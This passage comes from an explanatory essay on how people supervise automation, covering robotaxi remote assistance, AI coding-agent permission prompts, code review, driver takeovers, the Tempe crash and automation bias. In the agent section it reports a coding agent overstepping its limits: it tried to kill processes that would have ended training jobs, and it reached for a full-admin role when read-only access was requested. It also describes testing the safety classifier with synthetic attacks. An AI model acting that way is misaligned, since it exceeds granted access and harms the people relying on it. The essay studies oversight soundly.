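The companies can use a few agents for many vehicles because the vehicles do not need an immediate answer to stay safe. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that if nobody responds, a truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote to the senator that its cars request advice even in some situations they could handle confidently, and that they resolve a "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. A slow reply can then delay a stopped car's passengers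 and everyone behind it, but it does not make the car less safe, which keeps *d* low.

Several letters describe ways to keep demand within the staff's capacity. Zoox tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, brings in more people or transfers work to another centre. These measures matter most when a road closure or power cut makes many cars request help at once. The average ratio of cars to staff is then a poor guide to waiting times. To limit fatigue, May Mobility requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, whereas Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

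Fan-out also changes as the cars improve. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 but about 6 per cent by March 2026, because the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Fewer requests mean a longer neglect time. But if the remaining requests are harder, each may take longer, and the number of cars one person can supervise will rise less than it would from the drop in requests alone. Tesla allows its operators, as a last resort, to drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, which leaves them no attention for other cars.

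The person who receives a deferred case can also be wrong. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, according to a National Transportation Safety Board investigation cited by Markey's office. The companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Under the deferral rule, asking for help replaces the car's risk of error with the operator's, which helps only if the operator understands the scene better.

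### Permission prompts for AI agents

Software agents raise the same problems. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users could not start a large task and walk away. The prompts kept the agent's neglect time short however capable it was, which limited how many agents one person could run.

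Frequent prompts also lead people to stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness.

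In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers took part in a coding study without being told what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused 6 of the 116 that it missed.

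These results come from the company that sells the product. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user and may have been less careful. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline during a session, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

A variation on the deferral rule shows how this decline makes prompts less worthwhile. Let *s* be the share of commands that are dangerous, *h* the share of those that the user catches, and *C* the cost of the damage a dangerous command does. A prompt is worthwhile if *s* × *h* × *C* exceeds the cost of reading it. Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds of a programmer's time, worth 20 cents, and a dangerous command does $1,000 of damage. With a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, prompts are worthwhile if at least one command in 680 is dangerous. With a catch rate of 5 per cent, at least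 one in 250 must be dangerous. Adding prompts lowers the catch rate, which makes each one less worthwhile.

Many users avoid the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or turned off the prompts for shell commands. Requiring approval for every action can therefore lead people to let the program act without any approval.

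Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used a system called auto mode by default. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. In one case at Anthropic, the classifier stopped the agent from shutting down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialized chips.

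Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode and may use each mode for different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

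Asking the user to approve only risky actions reduces the load but brings back the problem of confident mistakes, because the user never sees a dangerous command that the classifier labels as safe. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

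People seem more critical of requests that involve larger decisions. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan describes the agent's goal, which the user can compare with what she wants. But approving a plan does not give her control over every step. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch, which a user who had approved only the goal would not have seen.

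### Review after the agent has finished

People can also let an agent work undisturbed and examine the result. Software teams already have a procedure for this, the pull request, in which a programmer proposes a change and colleagues can review it before it joins the shared code. The reviewer sees the finished work instead of hundreds of separate commands. However, agents may produce more work than people can review.

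He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of new pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

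The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a substantive review, which He and colleagues define as one with a written human comment, fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 by the end, so the number that received a substantive review still rose, from about 39 to about 65. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

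The company avoided an ever-growing queue by letting more work skip human review. AI-written changes still took about 20 per cent longer than comparable changes to get from first human review to approval, although they did not go through more rounds of revision.

The loss of human review did not cause an obvious fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the earlier human reviews may have prevented few serious defects. But these measures would miss security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain years later. The study also covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output and less pressure on reviewers.

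He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as production. Managers would set targets for the depth of review, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and monitor which code people no longer read. What may skip review should depend partly on whether anyone can undo a mistake. Reviewing a faulty code change late may only create some extra work, because the team can withdraw it. But an action that can't be undone, such as publishing confidential data, has to be checked before an agent takes it.

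## People who watch a machine and must take over

A programmer can make an AI agent wait for approval before it deletes a database, but nobody can approve every turn of an automated car's steering wheel. Instead, the person in the driver's seat watches and takes over when something goes wrong. She has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act in time to prevent a crash, and automation can make each of these steps harder.

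### Noticing

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to find out how long airborne radar operators' shifts should be. Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip.

After half an hour, the participants' accuracy in spotting the skips had fallen by about 10 per cent. It kept falling, but more slowly, for the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored it completely. Mackworth told some participants to expect more skips while an aircraft on a second display was in a "danger zone", but this made no difference. Others had to wait for telephone instructions as they watched. They did worse overall, but improved sharply after a message encouraged them to try harder.

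In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from experiments of this kind that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

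A 10 per cent decline does not make the task impossible, and the decline does not always occur. In the 1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration tested 48 men on a simulated radar display for two hours. Those with 16 targets on the screen showed a decline, but those with 4 or 8 did not. However, these men had ten signals to detect every half hour. The driver of a car that makes one dangerous mistake a year has far less to detect, and a two-hour experiment cannot measure how well she would watch for it.

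Automation can also hide a fault. Bainbridge pointed out that a control system compensates for a developing problem until it no longer can. For example, an autopilot may keep a plane level by steering against a failing engine, so the pilots notice nothing unusual until the autopilot reaches its limit.

### Understanding

Someone who notices a fault still needs situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. This takes time to build. Bainbridge reported that people who ran industrial plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine must act on what she can learn in the time she has.

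Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the problem by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. When the program failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it, much as a passenger may ride to a friend's house many times without learning the way.

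A meta-analysis later combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated and compared this order with people's results using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the results always rise with more automation, −1 if they always fall, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

| What the experiments measured | Average tau | Number of experiments |
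|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload, as people rated it themselves | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation thus tended to help during routine operation and hurt after a failure. These figures measure how consistent each trend was, not how large, so a designer cannot use them to predict whether an operator would recover one second later or one minute later. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

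The trade-off was strongest when the machine went from interpreting information to choosing the action. In six experiments that included this change, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although the second figure seems to come from only two of the six. A plausible explanation is that people who choose the action themselves have to keep working out what is going on.

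Some researchers had hoped that intermediate levels of automation would keep people sufficiently involved. Endsley and Kaber explored this idea in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). The combined results did not identify a level without this drawback. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, so the results may not carry over to experienced pilots or plant operators.

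### Deciding and acting without practice

Bainbridge observed that designers leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including handling most emergencies. Operators need more skill than usual in an emergency, but the machine has been doing the work that would have kept them in practice.

Bainbridge gave the example of changing the output of an industrial process. An experienced operator brings it to the new level smoothly with a few adjustments. A novice overshoots, corrects too far and makes the output swing back and forth. Someone who has only monitored the process for years may have become a novice again. When the output starts to swing, that person also has trouble telling whether the cause is the original fault or their own corrections.

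Operators also lose their knowledge of how the process works, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for using that knowledge. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would have no chance to acquire. At one plant she knew of, the operators switched the process to manual control at night unless managers were present.

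Her argument is persuasive, but her evidence that operators lose control skills was indirect. The studies she cited compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones rather than following experienced operators as they went without practice.

### How long a takeover takes

In a car, the whole sequence may have to fit into a few seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time, measured from a warning or the appearance of a hazard to the driver's first action, such as braking or steering, averaged 2.72 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a typical motorway speed, a car travels about 82 metres in that time.

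Average takeover times for individual groups ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on the situation. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels 40 metres. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual warning, although few experiments made this comparison. They were also about a second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment.

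Drivers at SAE level 3 and above, who may stop watching the road, averaged 2.80 seconds to take over, compared with 2.14 at level 2. This gap may be partly because the experiments at higher levels tended to give drivers more time. Even at level 2, it is uncertain how well drivers watch the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often with partial automation, but that the literature is mixed.

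Drivers who have more time to take over use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust their position. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cites the finding that longer time budgets generally lead to slower but better takeovers. Zhang and colleagues mention one earlier review that described less than 7 seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that described 10 seconds as adequate. At 30 metres per second, the car would have to recognize the problem 210 metres ahead to give 7 seconds' warning, or 300 metres ahead to give 10.

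Zhang and colleagues did not recommend a safe time budget. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep, rather than on the average driver. The averages also leave out people who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a mistake hurts nobody. A driver's first touch of the brake or wheel may also be the start of a dangerous manoeuvre.

### The Tempe crash

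On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo being tested by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an Uber test driver behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

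| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 miles per hour | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that the object will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
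| 1.5 | Switches to "other", partly in its lane; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Switches back to "bicycle", now fully in its path; can no longer steer around her; holds back the brakes | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Returns control to the driver | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

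The software detected Herzberg in time but did not correctly predict her path. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It could therefore treat someone walking steadily across the road as a series of new, stationary objects. It also never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to the investigators' findings reported in Fortune (2019), its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

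Once the software detected the danger, its rules kept it from braking hard. Uber's engineers were worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the software took no action for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder or more abruptly than set limits. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the software did not alert her during it. Afterwards, it could use its maximum permitted braking only if this would prevent the collision entirely. If hard braking would only make the collision less severe, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking might have served as a backup, but Uber had deactivated them while its system was driving.

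The driver was streaming a television show on her phone, although Uber's rules required her to watch the road and keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. At 45 miles per hour, the car would travel about 55 metres during an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds and then need about 22 metres to stop under full braking, a total of about 77 metres. The radar first detected Herzberg when the car was more than 100 metres from the point of impact.

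The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had removed the second person from each test car and rarely reviewed recordings from the camera pointed at the driver. This arrangement left the driver close to being a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. However, she could have taken control if she had been watching.

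Complacency explains her inattention better than the fatigue that Mackworth measured. Fatigue is a poor explanation because the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, and she had been looking away for long periods throughout the trip. Complacency can develop over many uneventful trips and be there from the first minute of the next one, and a rest break would not cure it.

### Ways to help the supervisor

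A camera can detect that a driver has looked away, but it cannot tell whether a driver who is looking at the road understands what she sees. Someone or something also has to respond to the camera in time. After the crash, Uber introduced live monitoring of its drivers and put a second person back in the car. The NTSB said this began to address the weaknesses in supervision, but it was judging the new procedures, not measuring a reduction in crashes. The telephone message in Mackworth's experiment suggests that a prompt can restore attention, at least for a while.

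A machine that recognizes danger earlier can give people more time to respond. The alert in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for a driver who needed 2.72 seconds to respond. Even an alert at 2.6 seconds, when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, would have come too late. An alert at the first detection would have given the driver 5.6 seconds, but the software then classified Herzberg as a vehicle outside the car's path. If it sounded an alarm for every such object, drivers would probably learn to ignore the alarms. Bainbridge likewise thought that people need alarms to notice rare faults but that too many flashing lights confuse them. To make earlier warnings possible, Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors that detect hazards further ahead and communication between vehicles.

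To counter the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impractical. In Zhang and colleagues' data, people took over faster the second time, which suggests that practice helps. But these were repeated trials within the same experiment, so they do not show whether the benefit lasts for months. Simulators cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She noted that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

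Designers can also leave more decisions to the operator. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments suggests keeping people involved in choosing actions if a poor recovery from failure would be a serious problem. This is likely to worsen performance, and may give the operator more work, on the many days when the automation would have worked properly.

The remaining option is for the machine to reach a safe state by itself. Bainbridge considered automatic shutdown the straightforward solution where stopping is simple and cheap. It does not work for an aircraft in flight, which someone or something has to keep stable. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system.

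Aurora's driverless trucks follow this approach when they pull off the road without waiting for a remote worker. Uber also changed its software after the crash so that the car could brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber made this estimate itself, after it had studied the crash in detail.

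A car that can stop by itself doesn't depend on a driver's reaction time, but it still has to detect when to stop. In Tempe, the software tracked Herzberg for about four seconds before it placed her even partly in the car's path. A rule to stop whenever the software predicted a collision would not have applied during those four seconds.

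## People who approve or reject what a machine proposes

A driver who has to take over from a car may have only a few seconds. A loan officer who reviews a program's recommendation has longer, because no letter goes out until she approves it. She can still make a mistake by approving a bad recommendation or rejecting a good one, and the value of her review depends on how often she does each.

Suppose a program recommends whether to grant or refuse 10,000 loans, and 5 per cent of its recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who mistakenly overturns 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct recommendations adds 190 errors.

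| Reviewer | Program's errors that remain | Errors the reviewer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Catches 90% of errors | 50 | 190 | 240 |
| Catches 30% of errors | 350 | 190 | 540 |

The reviewer who catches 30 per cent corrects 150 mistakes, yet the bank would make fewer errors without her. Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer catches more than she introduces. If *e* is the program's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that she catches and *f* the share of right recommendations that she overturns, the condition is:

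*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

If 5 per cent of a machine's recommendations are wrong, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one to correct more errors than she introduces. If she overturns 2 per cent of the right ones, she must overturn more than 38 per cent of the wrong ones.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the program improves. If only 1 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, there are 100 errors to catch, and the same reviewer adds 198 new ones. Even if she caught all 100, the bank would do better without her. A reviewer who was useful could therefore become harmful if the bank upgrades its program without changing the review.

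Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. If each mistake the reviewer catches would have done ten times as much harm as each one she adds, even the 30 per cent reviewer is worth having, because her 150 corrections prevent as much harm as 1,500 added errors would cause, and she adds only 190. A hospital may similarly accept many unnecessary follow-up examinations to avoid missing one cancer.

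### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias lowers the share of errors that a reviewer catches. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the loan officer refuses an applicant on the program's recommendation even though the file contains an obvious typing error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the program marks suspicious applications, the officer may overlook a forged payslip in an unmarked one.

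Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable. It leads reviewers to overturn a larger share of correct recommendations. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that researchers have mostly studied algorithm aversion and automation bias in different kinds of work. Studies of automation bias usually involve diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, while those of algorithm aversion usually involve forecasts, such as whether a student will do well, where even a good program makes some mistakes that everyone can see.

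The same reviewer can approve wrong recommendations and overturn right ones. She may approve a wrong refusal because she did not open the file, then overturn a sound one because the applicant made a good impression. Making her more suspicious of the program in general could help her catch a larger share of its errors, but could also lead her to overturn a larger share of its right recommendations.

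### Experiments with deliberate errors

Researchers commonly measure how often people catch a machine's errors by planting some. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, eighty students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, over eight short flights. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students who used it knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

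These students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. On average they underestimated the aid, thinking that about 82 per cent of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94 per cent. Many of them apparently stopped checking the aid even though they knew it could be wrong.

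The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it, because it helped with the 88 events on which it worked. The decision to install such an aid therefore depends on the seriousness of the events it gets wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, the radiologists saw a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced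 radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These gaps reflect both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed the same brain scans with and without AI. In these scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark. Very experienced readers called it unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings either way.

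Language models pose the same problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who received the original advice.

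The average includes the three cases with sound advice, so the physicians probably lost more on the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians would do better without the model. In ordinary use, the model would presumably be wrong in fewer than half of all cases.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used mistakes that a model made itself instead of ones planted by researchers. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

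CORA clearly helped the physicians, but it is less clear that their review improved on CORA's answers. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, and that the physicians' final answers were right in 608. The physicians caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors but introduced 67 of their own, mostly by keeping a wrong first answer. Their final answers therefore contained 128 errors, 36 more than if they had accepted every answer from CORA.

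That does not justify replacing dermatologists with CORA. The questions came from public tests, which may have been in a language model's training data, and a physician can learn things from a real patient that no multiple-choice question contains.

### Experience, training and accountability

Experience in reading scans gave some protection against wrong suggestions. The effect of familiarity with AI is less straightforward. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that the survey attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could switch their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

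People who were least familiar with AI had a 19 per cent probability of switching their answer after its advice. The probability peaked at 29 per cent among people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. But people who switch more often adopt more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so these figures measure how willing people were to take advice, not how well they judged it.

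In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) address this by counting wrong advice separately. They asked whether officers would defer too readily to military decision-support software, such as the systems that have recommended targets in Gaza. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 young civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university. After adjusting for differences such as performance in practice rounds, they estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

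Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because they counted a rejection whenever someone did not switch answers. Their 1,592 civilian trials are close to the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560), so the count seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

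Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The civilians had also taken the test three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used tools like ChatGPT. An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick provides more direct evidence. Training that focused on automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes sense because seeing a machine's advice can remind people that it may be wrong, but when the machine misses a problem, there is no advice to remind them. The trial in Pakistan shows that wrong advice can mislead physicians even after 20 hours of training.

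Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots in a flight simulator that they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whether or not they had been told they would be held accountable. They may have been more conscientious people. Rahwan expected that someone who bears the consequences of a mistake will try to prevent it, but this experiment suggests that formally telling people they are responsible may not be enough.

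### When a person improves on the machine

Most of these experiments compare how well people do with and without a machine. A company that could automate the decision entirely has just as much reason to compare people using the machine with the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and both together. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary.

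On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Two of the tasks they discuss show the difference. The same researchers used the same set-up for both, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each.

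| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

When people checked an AI's judgments about which hotel reviews were fake, they introduced four more errors than they caught for every 100 reviews. They did better when checking its identifications of birds, catching 17 more errors than they introduced per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing when the AI is wrong. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling a program that can.

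Most of the AI systems in those experiments predated ChatGPT. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find 420 papers and extract the numbers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second result comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so the agents may have made unnoticed mistakes. Still, the results are similar to those of the earlier analysis, which people did by hand on almost entirely different studies.

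Physicians can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

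These comparisons measure only task performance. If the law requires a human decision, or if people want one for the sake of dignity, using the AI alone is not an option, and the relevant measure is how much better a person performs with the AI than without it.

Outside the laboratory, a reviewer often knows things that the machine does not. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a program used administrative records to give each call a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled some of the riskiest calls "mandatory" investigations, which a worker could decline only with a supervisor's approval. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and the researchers later calculated what the program should have displayed.

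The workers investigated 66 per cent of all calls with the mandatory label, but only 57 per cent of those that had received it by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 per cent of the others. Of the families they investigated in this range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

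The hotline workers still followed most of the mistaken labels, and the corrected score is only an estimate of a child's risk. But the workers did much better than Skitka's students. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers had heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the program existed. CORA's physicians had only the text of the question, which CORA had also read. The hotline workers' advantage may not last, because workers who join later will never have made these decisions without a score.

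Another study in real clinics found little sign that doctors deferred to a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. Nobody planted errors in those assessments, so the comparison does not show how many the doctors would have caught.

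### Changing how people review

One proposed remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the machine's advice, so that they have their own answer to compare with it. However, they then do all the work themselves, and the machine saves no time. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered before seeing advice from CORA. When the physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they still gave up their answer in 17 of 48 cases. The study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so judging first may have helped, but it did not prevent deference.

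*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes a study in which radiology residents rated mammograms and then reconsidered their ratings with AI. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the usual reason was trust in the AI. A hospital that asks its doctors how sure they are may therefore partly be measuring how much they trust the AI.

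Explanations are supposed to help a reviewer tell good advice from bad. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when its advice came with explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory, because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The average can rise even when people check less. In the loan example, an explanation might persuade the 30 per cent reviewer to stop checking and approve everything. Errors would fall from 540 to 500, which would look like an improvement in an experiment. To detect this, researchers have to measure separately how people respond to right and wrong advice.

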